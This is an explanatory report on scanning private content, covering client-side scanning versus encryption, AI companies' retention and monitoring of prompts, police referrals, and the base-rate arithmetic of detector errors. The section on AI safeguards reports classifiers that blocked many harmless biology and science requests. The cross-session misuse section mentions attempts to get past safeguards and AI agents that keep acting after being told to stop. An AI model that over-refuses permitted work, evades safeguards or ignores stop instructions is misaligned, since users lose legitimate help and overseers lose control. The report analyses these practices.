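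The IWF argues that device scanning would be effective partly by citing the fall in reports of abuse material after Meta added end-to-end encryption to its Messenger app in December 2023. Reports fell by around 40%, or 6.9 million, within a year. The fall is a good indication of how much server scanning had been finding, but a weaker indication of the number of offenders, because Levy and Robinson believe that many such reports come from people who share an image in disgust or as a bad joke. A phone that only blocks uploads would give the police no new leads, although it could still spare victims from having their images shared again.

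Public support for upload prevention appears strong. IWF's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos* reports that 88% of UK adults surveyed want the government to require it. The question covered only abuse images, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept the same software looking for other things.

The IWF also cites Apple's abandoned system as proof that such prevention is technically feasible. The design is good evidence that private matching is possible, but Apple dropped the system because it might be misused.

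### Whether scanning breaks end-to-end encryption

The IWF says that upload prevention doesn't "break" encryption, while Abelson and colleagues say that encryption is "moot" once software has scanned the message. The two sides partly mean different things by "encryption", since end-to-end encryption involves a cipher, a promise to users, and control of a device.

The cipher is the mathematics that scrambles the message. Scanning happens before encryption or after decryption and does not weaken the cipher, so the IWF is right in this sense.

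The promise is that only Ana and Ben learn what the message contains. The phone can block a photo without breaking that promise if it notifies no one else, but sending a report to the service breaks it, even if the report is only the word "match".

Control is Ana's power to decide what software on her phone does with her messages. If a government or company can make her phone check her messages for its own purposes, she has lost some control even if the check never flags one. The table applies the three tests to scanning designs in an encrypted chat.

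| Design | Cipher | Promise | Who controls the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 matching, if used for messages | Intact | Broken once an account passes the threshold | Apple and the suppliers of the list |
| Upload prevention | Intact | Kept if the phone informs nobody else | The service and the keeper of the list |
| Classifier that reports to the service | Intact | Broken whenever it flags a message, rightly or wrongly | The service, or a government that orders the scan |
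| Ben's own fraud check | Intact | Kept | Ben |

The IWF compares upload prevention with the checks that messaging apps already make for malware, and with the previews they fetch for web links before encrypting a message. These examples show that software can read a message on the phone without weakening the cipher. Abelson and colleagues reply that the difference is control, since antivirus software works for the phone's owner and a police scanner works against them. Upload prevention falls somewhere in between, because it restricts what the owner can send but doesn't report them.

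The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) defines a systemic vulnerability as one that could affect any user beyond the targeted device. The organization, which campaigns for an open and secure internet, recommends rejecting client-side scanning altogether. This kind of vulnerability is why control matters even for upload prevention, since anyone who corrupts the list or the update system affects every phone at once.

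The ambiguity can also affect legislation. A law may promise not to weaken encryption and still allow scanning on the phone, if the promise covers only the cipher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) therefore welcomed the protection for encryption in the EU governments' position on a proposed child-abuse law, but asked for an explicit statement that client-side scanning can't coexist with encryption. It is reasonable to ask lawmakers which of the three things they intend to protect. A flat statement that scanning breaks encryption would wrongly cover Ben's fraud check and perhaps Apple's warnings to children.

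### Images that match no list

The argument for client-side scanning relies mostly on matching known images. AI image generators weaken that argument, because finding newly generated pictures requires a classifier. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (Akalin and Giaretta, 2026) points out that the European Commission's original 2022 proposal would have allowed detection orders for "known or new" abuse material. The EU governments have since removed these orders from their own version of the text.

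Apple stressed in 2021 that NeuralHash was not a classifier. It had not been trained on abuse images and could only detect whether two pictures were versions of the same image. According to Levy and Robinson, classifiers look for features such as nudity, apparent age and body position. Services already run such classifiers on servers.

Replacing the list with a classifier removes several of the safeguards in Apple's design. An auditor can check whether each entry on a list belongs there, but a classifier has no list of targets, so the auditor can inspect only its training data and its decisions on test images.

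A classifier's mistakes are also harder to resolve. When a hash matches by accident, a reviewer can usually see at once that the photo is not the listed image. A classifier flags pictures that resemble abuse, so its mistakes are likely to include photos of children in the bath, teenagers on a beach, and medical photos that parents send to a doctor. Someone has to look at these private pictures and decide what they show.

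A threshold also helps less with a classifier. Apple's figure of one in a trillion holds only if an innocent account rarely produces several false matches. This is plausible for accidental hash matches among unrelated photos. But if a parent has 40 similar pictures of a toddler in a paddling pool, a classifier that wrongly flags one may wrongly flag most of them. A threshold of 30 might then single out innocent parents instead of protecting them. How often classifiers make such mistakes is a separate question.

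Putting a classifier on every phone creates further risks. Researchers have extracted sensitive training data from other models, which would be serious if the classifier had been trained on abuse images. Levy and Robinson add that offenders could use a copied classifier to search the web for such images, although they think child-protection groups could use stronger models to find and remove them.

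Text scanning raises the same problems, because there is no list of known grooming conversations. Levy and Robinson cite research suggesting that software can recognise grooming fairly accurately. Anderson objects that the researchers trained their system on sexual conversations between adults and on adults posing as children, not on real cases, and that it needed between 26 and 161 messages on average to raise an alarm. That delay weakens the case for using it to stop an offender early.

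### Scanners that warn only the user

Many of these objections are weaker if the phone reports to nobody. In 2021 Apple announced the feature now called Communication Safety alongside its photo matching, and kept it when it dropped the matching. A classifier on a child's device looks for nudity in pictures that the child receives or is about to send. If it detects any, the device blurs the picture, warns the child and offers advice. Apple doesn't learn what the picture shows or that there was a warning.

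The original plan included one report, a notification to parents who had chosen this option if their child under 13 viewed or sent a picture despite two warnings. Apple argued that the child always had a choice and knew about the notification beforehand, but a child with abusive parents might still have good reason to fear it. By 2023, according to Pitz, children could contact a trusted person themselves. Neuenschwander wrote that Communication Safety was then on by default for all child accounts and also covered video, and that Apple had added a similar optional warning for adults. Other companies could build the same technology into their apps.

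A false alarm here only blurs a harmless picture, so a classifier used for warnings can have an error rate that would be too high for reporting. But if the warnings are too frequent, people will stop reading them.

Google takes a similar approach to fraud. Its scam detection for Android messages and phone calls, introduced from late 2024, uses AI on the phone to look for patterns typical of scams and alerts the person being targeted. The phone can do this without sending the conversation to Google. The in-browser check that Cohen built for web pages also reports only to the user, and explains why a page looks dangerous. It uses language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the smaller ones perform less well, so protecting privacy this way reduces accuracy somewhat.

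The two sides of the scanning dispute nearly agree on warnings shown to the user. Levy and Robinson suggest running a language model on the phone to warn a child when a conversation looks like grooming and encourage the child to report it. Anderson, who rejects mandatory scanning of messages, accepts that an alarm under the user's control might well be lawful.

A warning helps only someone who wants protection, so it doesn't stop two offenders who exchange images willingly. Many groomed children also don't report the abuse, because they are ashamed, under the offender's control or unaware of what is happening. For some of these cases, such as when a groomer is making immediate plans to meet a child, Levy and Robinson would consider letting the phone report without asking. The software could be identical, but the child would no longer decide who learns about the conversation.

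## AI companies reading prompts to find misuse

An AI company already has the prompt in readable form, so it can look for misuse without weakening any encryption. By contrast, the bank needs a forged certificate to read Ben's webmail, and a messaging service needs a scanner on Ana's phone to check her photos. Customers argue with the AI company about how long it may keep the text, who may see it and whom it may tell about it.

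### From an automatic check to a police report

People often use "monitoring" for four different practices.

While the model is answering each request, a classifier scores the prompt or the answer, and the company can block either one. This doesn't require storing the prompt or the answer. Anthropic's real-time classifiers keep running for customers with zero data retention, according to its *Covered Models*.

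Automated analysis compares requests from different days and accounts, so the company has to keep some record of them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs the logs to protect its services or other people.

In human review, an employee reads a conversation that software has flagged. This can correct the software's mistakes, but it exposes the text to a person. In a referral, the company sends a conversation to the police on its own initiative. With a warrant, by contrast, the police already suspect someone when they approach the company.

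Zero data retention rules out most analysis of stored text and most human review, but the checks on each request still run. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child abuse material so that staff can examine them, because US law requires AI companies to report such material.

### The dispute over 30 days of storage

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as Covered Models, its term for models capable enough to create elevated risk if misused. It stores prompts and answers for these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep them. The rule also applies when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers with zero-retention contracts could keep those terms for older Claude models. According to Anthropic's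 *API and data retention*, they could also turn on storage for one workspace without changing the others.

Many customers in regulated industries objected for practical reasons. A firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts, as Anthropic acknowledged. Some firms also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

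OpenAI offered such customers an alternative on 19 August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related requests while keeping the company's zero-retention promise. The post doesn't name Anthropic, but it mentions recent deployments that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies the same day.

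On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system under which customers can hold the stored text themselves. The company had discussed the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Eligible customers would have zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until the new system was ready.

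Both companies have since begun deployment. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective, dates the start of OpenAI's phased rollout to 22 September. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for that month and has evidently issued it, since by late November its developer documentation was referring customers to one of the paper's appendices. In early December Anthropic's documentation listed its system among the available arrangements, although Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* still described general availability as yet to come. The temporary zero-retention option remains and now includes Fable 5.2, which joined the Covered Models in November.

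### Who holds the text and who gets the alert

In both designs, the customer can encrypt the stored text with its own keys while the AI company's software analyses it. The designs differ mainly in where alerts go.

| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, if it chooses this option |
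| Who holds the keys | The customer, or OpenAI and the customer jointly | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What software reads | Each request, then stored requests that it flagged or sampled | Each request, then a rolling window of traffic |
| Who gets the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer |
| Who reviews it | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic |
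| Who is left out | Consumer subscribers | Consumer subscribers |

Both arrangements change what "zero data retention" means. The older contracts didn't require the customer to keep any text. Under the new ones, Anthropic explains, "not stored" means that Anthropic doesn't store the text, but a sealed copy goes to the customer's own storage. OpenAI's system similarly encrypts flagged or sampled exchanges and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days, according to Convective. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record. A bank that used to keep no record of its staff's prompts may now have one that a thief could steal or a court could order it to produce, although encryption would make a stolen copy hard to use.

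OpenAI uses the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to act against an account. Its staff can't see the text, which protects privacy but sacrifices some accuracy because they can't check whether the software was wrong. Customers who want to appeal may have to share the text themselves. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who thinks the design is entirely feasible but its alerts will be hard to verify.

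In its announcement, Anthropic names only the customer as a recipient of flags. This suits cases of stolen logins and rogue employees, because the customer wants to stop both, but it would do little if the customer were the attacker. Both companies restrict these arrangements to organisations they consider eligible, so a criminal group would first have to pass as a legitimate business.

The two companies' policies are also more similar than they seemed in August. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice. It can then keep the text in encrypted logs on its own systems, without human review unless the law requires it. It can also store flagged content and have people read it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can thus require storage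 for customers it selects, while Anthropic began by requiring it for everyone who used its strongest models.

People with ordinary subscriptions get neither arrangement. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* lists ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as excluded, and Anthropic's zero-retention terms leave out its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. A bank can keep its draft contracts under its own keys, while Ana's message about her brother stays on the AI company's servers. The difference comes more from the banks' bargaining power than from how sensitive the text is. Lawsuits can also expose consumer chats in bulk. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

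### What "staff cannot see it" leaves open

OpenAI promises that its personnel won't have access to customers' content, but its software still has access. The text is readable while the model answers, and the safety system has to read it again to compare it with other requests. Customer-held keys stop employees from browsing the stored copies and protect the text if someone steals it, but they don't stop the company from changing what its software looks for.

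Even an alert that quotes none of a conversation also reveals something about it. Suppose lawyers defending a client accused of making a toxin ask a model how the substance works. An alert marked "biological, high severity" would give the AI company information about their case. The formal definition of encryption rules out this kind of leak, so a system that sends alerts can't offer the privacy of an end-to-end encrypted chat, however narrow the alert is.

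The promise would be stronger if customers could verify which code reads their text, for instance inside a trusted execution environment. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that such technology can offer better guarantees than a policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems (*Improving Safety with Privacy*). Updates are difficult because the company has to change its detectors whenever attackers change their methods, and customers would have to verify the new code each time.

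### Whether misuse shows only across sessions

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their systems by arguing that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. OpenAI mentions repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, groups that coordinate across accounts, threats disguised as routine research, and AI agents that keep acting after being told to stop. Anthropic adds stolen logins. The argument is plausible, and the customer who asked for three harmless-looking scripts in one week shows how such misuse could go unnoticed.

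There is little public evidence, though. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's gives the number of attacks that the company found only by comparing requests. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", but that covers all kinds of misuse, including fraud that checking a single request might catch.

OpenAI's behaviour is some indirect evidence that checking each request is not enough. OpenAI was competing for customers who disliked storage, and its easiest sales pitch would have been that such checks were enough. Instead it asked customers to set up storage for a month of records. A company seldom makes its product harder to use to solve a problem that doesn't exist, so OpenAI's agreement with Anthropic, its rival, is stronger evidence than Anthropic's defence of its own rule.

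Since September, Anthropic has offered eligible organisations a temporary exemption that lets them use the same powerful models in their own internal applications without stored-traffic analysis. It still checks each request. Anthropic presumably judged the extra risk tolerable for a few months, which suggests that cross-session analysis may matter much less for a bank's internal tools than for a stranger's new account, unless someone steals the bank's login.

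Both companies could settle much of this without exposing anyone's prompts by publishing how many confirmed cases of serious misuse their systems found and how many of those the checks on single requests had missed.

### What a month of storage adds

The longer a company stores prompts, the more slowly an attacker has to work to stay hidden. Suppose someone splits a job into five requests. If they send one a day, seven days of storage is enough to catch all five together. If they send one every twelve days, the company never holds more than three at once, even with 30 days of storage. Storing prompts for 30 days instead of seven therefore helps against patient attackers, but it also leaves more than four times as much text at risk at any time.

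Storage also lets a company that discovers a new method of attack search the past month's text for earlier users of that method, whom no check at the time could have found. This is a good reason to keep text for a while, but it doesn't explain why the period should be 30 days, and neither company has said why a month is better than a week or a quarter. Anthropic's announcement of the new safeguards doesn't specify the length of its rolling window.

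Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information about earlier requests. A company could store a short label for each request, such as "lists machines on a network" or "uploads files in small pieces", and delete the text. Labels might reveal the customer with the three scripts. But a reviewer couldn't check whether a label was right, and the company couldn't search old requests for a pattern that its labels don't describe. Labels also disclose a good deal about a customer's work, so they reduce the intrusion but don't end it.

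### Attackers with other models or other people's accounts

The attackers the NCSC described this autumn used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and the storage rule fails to cover these in different ways.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending prompts to a company. When Anthropic starts storing text, attackers who find such a model good enough are unaffected, while honest customers of Fable 5 lose some privacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminals want to use a Covered Model. If 60 of them find an open model good enough, and checks on each request stop 30 of the others, stored traffic can help against at most 10. Nobody has published real figures for any of these quantities.

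Anthropic's rule takes some account of this, because it applies only to the most capable models. An older Claude model gives an attacker little that an open model can't, so the company has less reason to store the prompts sent to it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should take Fable 5 off the list of covered models once open models can do the same damage. The company says it will update the list as designations change, but all six models designated since June are still on it.

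People who buy resold access to an AI model work through a reseller's account or a stolen login, so their prompts still reach the company. A month of traffic could reveal that one account has suddenly started handling unrelated jobs in several languages. Cross-session analysis may be the company's most effective tool against this kind of misuse. An account without any storage is therefore more useful to a thief, because nobody can later reconstruct what the thief did.

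A narrower rule would require data retention only for customers who want the riskiest abilities. Anthropic already does this in a programme that organisations can join for wider access in cybersecurity work. Participants must allow data retention unless they have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. A penetration tester who wants fewer refusals, for example, agrees to closer monitoring.

### When the company goes to the police

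Corporate customers mostly argue about storage. For consumers, the most serious consequence of having their prompts read is a report to the police. Cheon and colleagues describe two cases that ended very differently.

In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, Anthropic's staff reviewed them, and the company notified the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She says she was using Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews report that the paper cites.

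In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The two cases show how a company could err by reporting a user or by not reporting one. If the woman in Florida was only venting, the report led to the arrest of someone who had threatened nobody except in a private text. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had warning signs about a future killer and did not share them. It is unclear whether the Florida report was a mistake, or whether the police could have prevented the killings. More reading would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because software had already flagged the account and people had already reviewed it. OpenAI did not report the account because it had concluded that the conversations showed no credible and imminent plan, so the decision depended on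 how much evidence it required.

Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for such decisions, drawn largely from US rules on when doctors, therapists and communications providers may break confidentiality to prevent harm. A referral that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. One that fails a "presumptive" criterion is justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. "Recommended" criteria add protection but aren't necessary. In October 2026 three of the researchers compared the criteria with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

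| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Harm about to occur | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | None required it |
| Judgement based on facts, made by a person, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI stated that people decide; none published the deciding facts |
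| Recipient suited to the risk | Recommended | Only OpenAI limited police referrals to risks to others |
| No more information than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft named the types and promised limits |
| State control over later use as evidence | Recommended | Not assessed, since it is up to the state |
| Notice beforehand and notification afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI explained both its procedure and its criteria; none promised to tell the user afterwards |

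OpenAI does best in this comparison, but its lead depends on whether its safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy. The safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, while the privacy policy also allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property. Cheon and colleagues give precedence to the safety notice because it is more specific. If the privacy policy takes precedence instead, no company has narrowed its referrals. No company has stated which of its documents takes precedence. Anthropic's terms cover serious harm to people or property, and the company reserves the right to report inputs, outputs and actions without setting a limit.

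The study measures what companies publish, and a company with vague documents may still make careful decisions. The three evaluators agreed on 41 of 48 final judgements, but all three are authors of the paper and used the same guidelines, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria are right. The finding that no company discloses the deciding facts is more robust, because it holds whichever document takes precedence.

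In February 2026, after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had already made its criteria more flexible. It can now refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method or a time. This should make it less likely to miss an attack, but it will probably also report more people who would never have hurt anyone. Cheon and colleagues would still generally require an imminent threat. They would make an exception for conversations that show concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, if a human reviewer confirms that the user intends an attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out. For lesser concerns, they suggest warnings, account restrictions and pointers to counselling. They don't report whether the Tumbler Ridge conversations showed such preparations, so it is hard to know if their exception would have led to a call to the police.

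Companies may fear that publishing the deciding facts would teach attackers what to leave out. That is a reasonable worry about publishing a detection algorithm, which Cheon and colleagues don't ask companies to do. It is a much weaker objection to publishing the factors they have in mind, such as a named target or a purchased gun, because anyone planning an attack could guess that these would alarm a reader.

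## How often automated inspection is wrong

Before anyone at an AI company can decide whether to call the police, software has to pick out a dangerous conversation from many harmless ones. The bank's proxy and a scanner on Ana's phone have the same task. The third premise of the argument for reading private content is that software does this with tolerable error. Whether that is true depends heavily on how rare attacks are, which a supplier's advertised accuracy usually leaves out.

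### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Four quantities matter:

- The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate, b, is the share of all items that are harmful.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Of all the items checked, a share b × d is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and flagged. Therefore:

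precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table shows how a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would perform in two invented examples, a service that scans users' images and a company gateway that inspects connections.

| | Image service, one day | Company gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Base rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
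| Harmful items | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 990 | 99 |
| False alarms | about 1 million | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 0.1% | about 9% |

The detector is about 90 times as precise at the gateway, only because harmful items are 100 times as common there.

To make its alarms more reliable, the image service has to reduce false alarms, because catching every unlawful image would add only ten true alarms a day. For half of its alarms to be right, it could raise only 990 false ones a day among nearly a billion harmless images. That is a false positive rate of about one in a million, a thousand times lower than 0.1%.

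Real base rates can be this low. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers companies that scanned messages voluntarily in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as child abuse material, or 2.7 per million. LinkedIn found two such images among more than 24 million from the EU. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LinkedIn would also have had about 24,000 false alarms. These counts include only what the companies found, so the true base rates are probably somewhat higher.

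### Known images, new images and grooming

False alarms are rarest when software only looks for copies of known images by their perceptual hashes. The most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, has a false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion, according to the Commission's report. The figure comes from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. At that rate, the image service would see one false match about every 50 days. Apple's test of NeuralHash found three false matches in 100 million photos. At that rate, the service would see about 30 false matches a day, and 97% of its alarms would still be correct.

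A match shows only that a picture closely resembles one on the list. It does not show whether the picture is illegal in the sender's country or why the person sent it.

Detecting new images requires a classifier. The Commission reports that Thorn, a US non-profit that supplies detection software, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only for a particular mix of pictures. In a test set of 11,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show abuse, a detector that catches 99% of the abuse pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 990 true alarms and 10 false ones, which is 99% precision. At Microsoft's figure of 2.7 items per million, the same detector's precision would be below 0.3%. Both of Thorn's figures may be correct for its own tests, but the 99% is of little use for predicting precision on private messages, where far fewer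 than one picture in eleven shows abuse.

This matters more as AI image generators spread. NCMEC, the US clearing house, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before.

Grooming detection is harder still to assess. The Commission cites a research review in which machine-learning methods reached 92% accuracy, meaning 92% of their decisions were right. Accuracy is nearly useless for judging how well a program detects rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. In a million such conversations, a detector that judged 92% of both kinds correctly would flag 92 of the 100 that involve grooming, along with about 80,000 that do not.

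Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported a more useful figure, the precision of its detection software. Its moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 cases that the software had flagged as grooming, which is surprisingly high. Grooming may be more common on an app for meeting strangers than in chats among friends and relatives, or Yubo may flag only the most obvious cases. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many cases the software missed.

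### Error figures from the companies that scan

EU rules required companies that scanned messages voluntarily to report their errors. The five that submitted reports calculated them in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Actions on content that Meta reversed |
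| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed after an appeal |
| Microsoft | None | None | Microsoft said it had too little data |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action |

None of these figures is a false positive rate, because no company divided its errors by the number of harmless items it had checked. Google divided by the number of items its software had flagged, so its 2023 error rate of about one in 90 doesn't contradict PhotoDNA's one in 50 billion. The two can't be compared unless Google discloses how many harmless items it checked.

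Meta's percentages probably understate how often it is wrong. In 2023 its users appealed against action on about 254,500 items, roughly 7% of the total, and Meta reversed its decision on fewer than one in twenty of those. Reversals leave out wrongly flagged people who never appealed, whether from embarrassment or because they expected to lose.

Only Yubo's figure covers new images and grooming. Google also uses AI to find new images, but its figure covers only hash matching, so the reports give no error rate for a large company's classifier. They also give no detection rates, so readers can't tell from them how much abuse the software missed.

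The Commission had complained of similar gaps in its first report, in December 2023. Its second report concluded that the data were insufficient to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was not. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, calls this a logical fallacy. Breyer is right that missing data can't justify a measure whose supporters have to show it is necessary. But Breyer's charge of "double-digit error rates" rests on Yubo alone, and the errors of a small app's grooming detector are weak evidence about hash matching at Google.

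### Reports that reach the police

Company figures end with the company's own reviewers or its appeals process. Police figures cover what happens next, and they are much worse.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. According to a 2025 press release by the BKA, the interior ministry (BMI) and the federal commissioner for child abuse issues (UBSKM), 106,353 of them (52%) were relevant under German criminal law. A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, just under half of that year's total. Meister (2026) found in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that in June 2026 the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day, about half of them irrelevant. The EU's temporary permission for voluntary scanning had lapsed in April, but several large companies continued scanning on other legal grounds.

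Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, describes the irrelevant half as false reports. That is too strong if she means that the software misread the pictures, because a hash match can be correct and the picture still lawful in Germany. Sweden told the Commission that some reports it received did not describe crimes under Swedish law. The German figure is therefore a good measure of how often the whole system sends police something they can't use, but a poor measure of detector error.

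Not all relevant reports become cases. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president as saying that it forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024. That equals 8% of the number of reports, but a larger share may have been useful, because one case can combine many reports about the same person. Denmark opened 2,474 cases from 7,556 reports in 2022, but only 2,097 from 10,918 in 2024. Sweden received 22,592 NCMEC reports in 2023 and attributed 95 convictions that year to NCMEC reports, although convictions often follow reports from earlier years. It also ran a national operation that year to work through low-priority reports dating back to 2018.

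Germany publishes no comparable count of outcomes. In September 2026 members of the AfD party asked the government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026), in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*).

Some of the waste comes from how companies write reports. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a study of the CyberTipline, the system through which NCMEC receives reports. They found that the main difficulty was deciding which reports to pursue. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded a single image, and an officer cannot tell from them which one would uncover ongoing abuse and which would lead nowhere.

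The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the study, lists what makes a report usable: the internet address of the upload, the time, information about the victim, and the file or chat itself. Many reports lack some of these. Companies also have to report illegal pictures that people shared in outrage or as a joke. If their staff don't tick the form's box for memes, police spend time closing reports that lead to no offender worth pursuing.

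The people interviewed still considered the system enormously valuable because it leads to rescues and prosecutions. Europol, the EU's police agency, handled 1.1 million such reports for 24 countries in 2025, and its director stressed their importance to investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several key improvements within months of the Stanford study, but the German figures suggest that much of the problem remains.

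### Harmless requests that AI companies block

AI companies publish less about their errors than companies that scan messages do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry diverted requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests.

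The 5% figure is the share of sessions that trigger the safeguards, including both true and false alarms. Each session may contain many requests. Suppose that 5% of a million sessions trigger the safeguards and that 1,000 sessions involve real misuse. Even if the software catches all 1,000, it also diverts 49,000 sessions from people who meant no harm.

How often safeguards trigger also varies widely by subject, which an average across all sessions doesn't show. Someone who writes marketing copy may never trigger one, while a biology student may do so many times a day. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for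 launch" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon and the company needed more time to teach the classifier finer distinctions. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. By the company's later standard, most of the biology requests it had diverted at launch were safe to answer.

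Whether the remaining cases count as errors depends partly on the definition. Anthropic still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design regardless of who asks, because the same answer can help a drug developer or an attacker. A classifier that stops a vaccine researcher is working as Anthropic intended, but the researcher loses a legitimate use of the model. Anthropic hasn't published a precision or a detection rate for these classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how many attackers they stop for each researcher they turn away.

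### Which remedies need more reading

Defenders of inspection have good replies to the base-rate problem. Some need no further access to private content, and others need a lot.

**Weighing the harm of an error.** A false alarm that blocks a web page does much less harm than one that sends police to a family's home. If acting on a true alarm does an amount of good B, and acting on a false one does an amount of harm C, then acting is worthwhile when precision exceeds C / (B + C). If stopping a malicious page does 100 times as much good as blocking a harmless one does harm, precision has to exceed only about 1%, and the gateway's 9% is ample. But 9% would be a poor basis for accusing an employee of theft. With the image service's 0.1%, reporting every alarm to the police would make sense only if each correct report did about 1,000 times as much good as each wrong one did harm. An AI company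 can therefore reasonably divert a request on much weaker evidence than it would need for a police referral, and it can match its response to the evidence in this way without reading any more private content.

Raising the detector's threshold so that it flags only items with very high scores exposes no more private content, but it misses more attacks. An account-level threshold, such as Apple's 30 matches, requires the system to keep a running record of each account, and it works badly when one innocent person's pictures all resemble each other.

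Scanning fewer people can raise precision. If the image service checked only accounts it already had grounds to suspect, and one image in 1,000 in those accounts was unlawful, the same detector's precision would rise from 0.1% to about 50%. This is the only remedy here that reduces how much private content is read, but it misses offenders who have attracted no suspicion.

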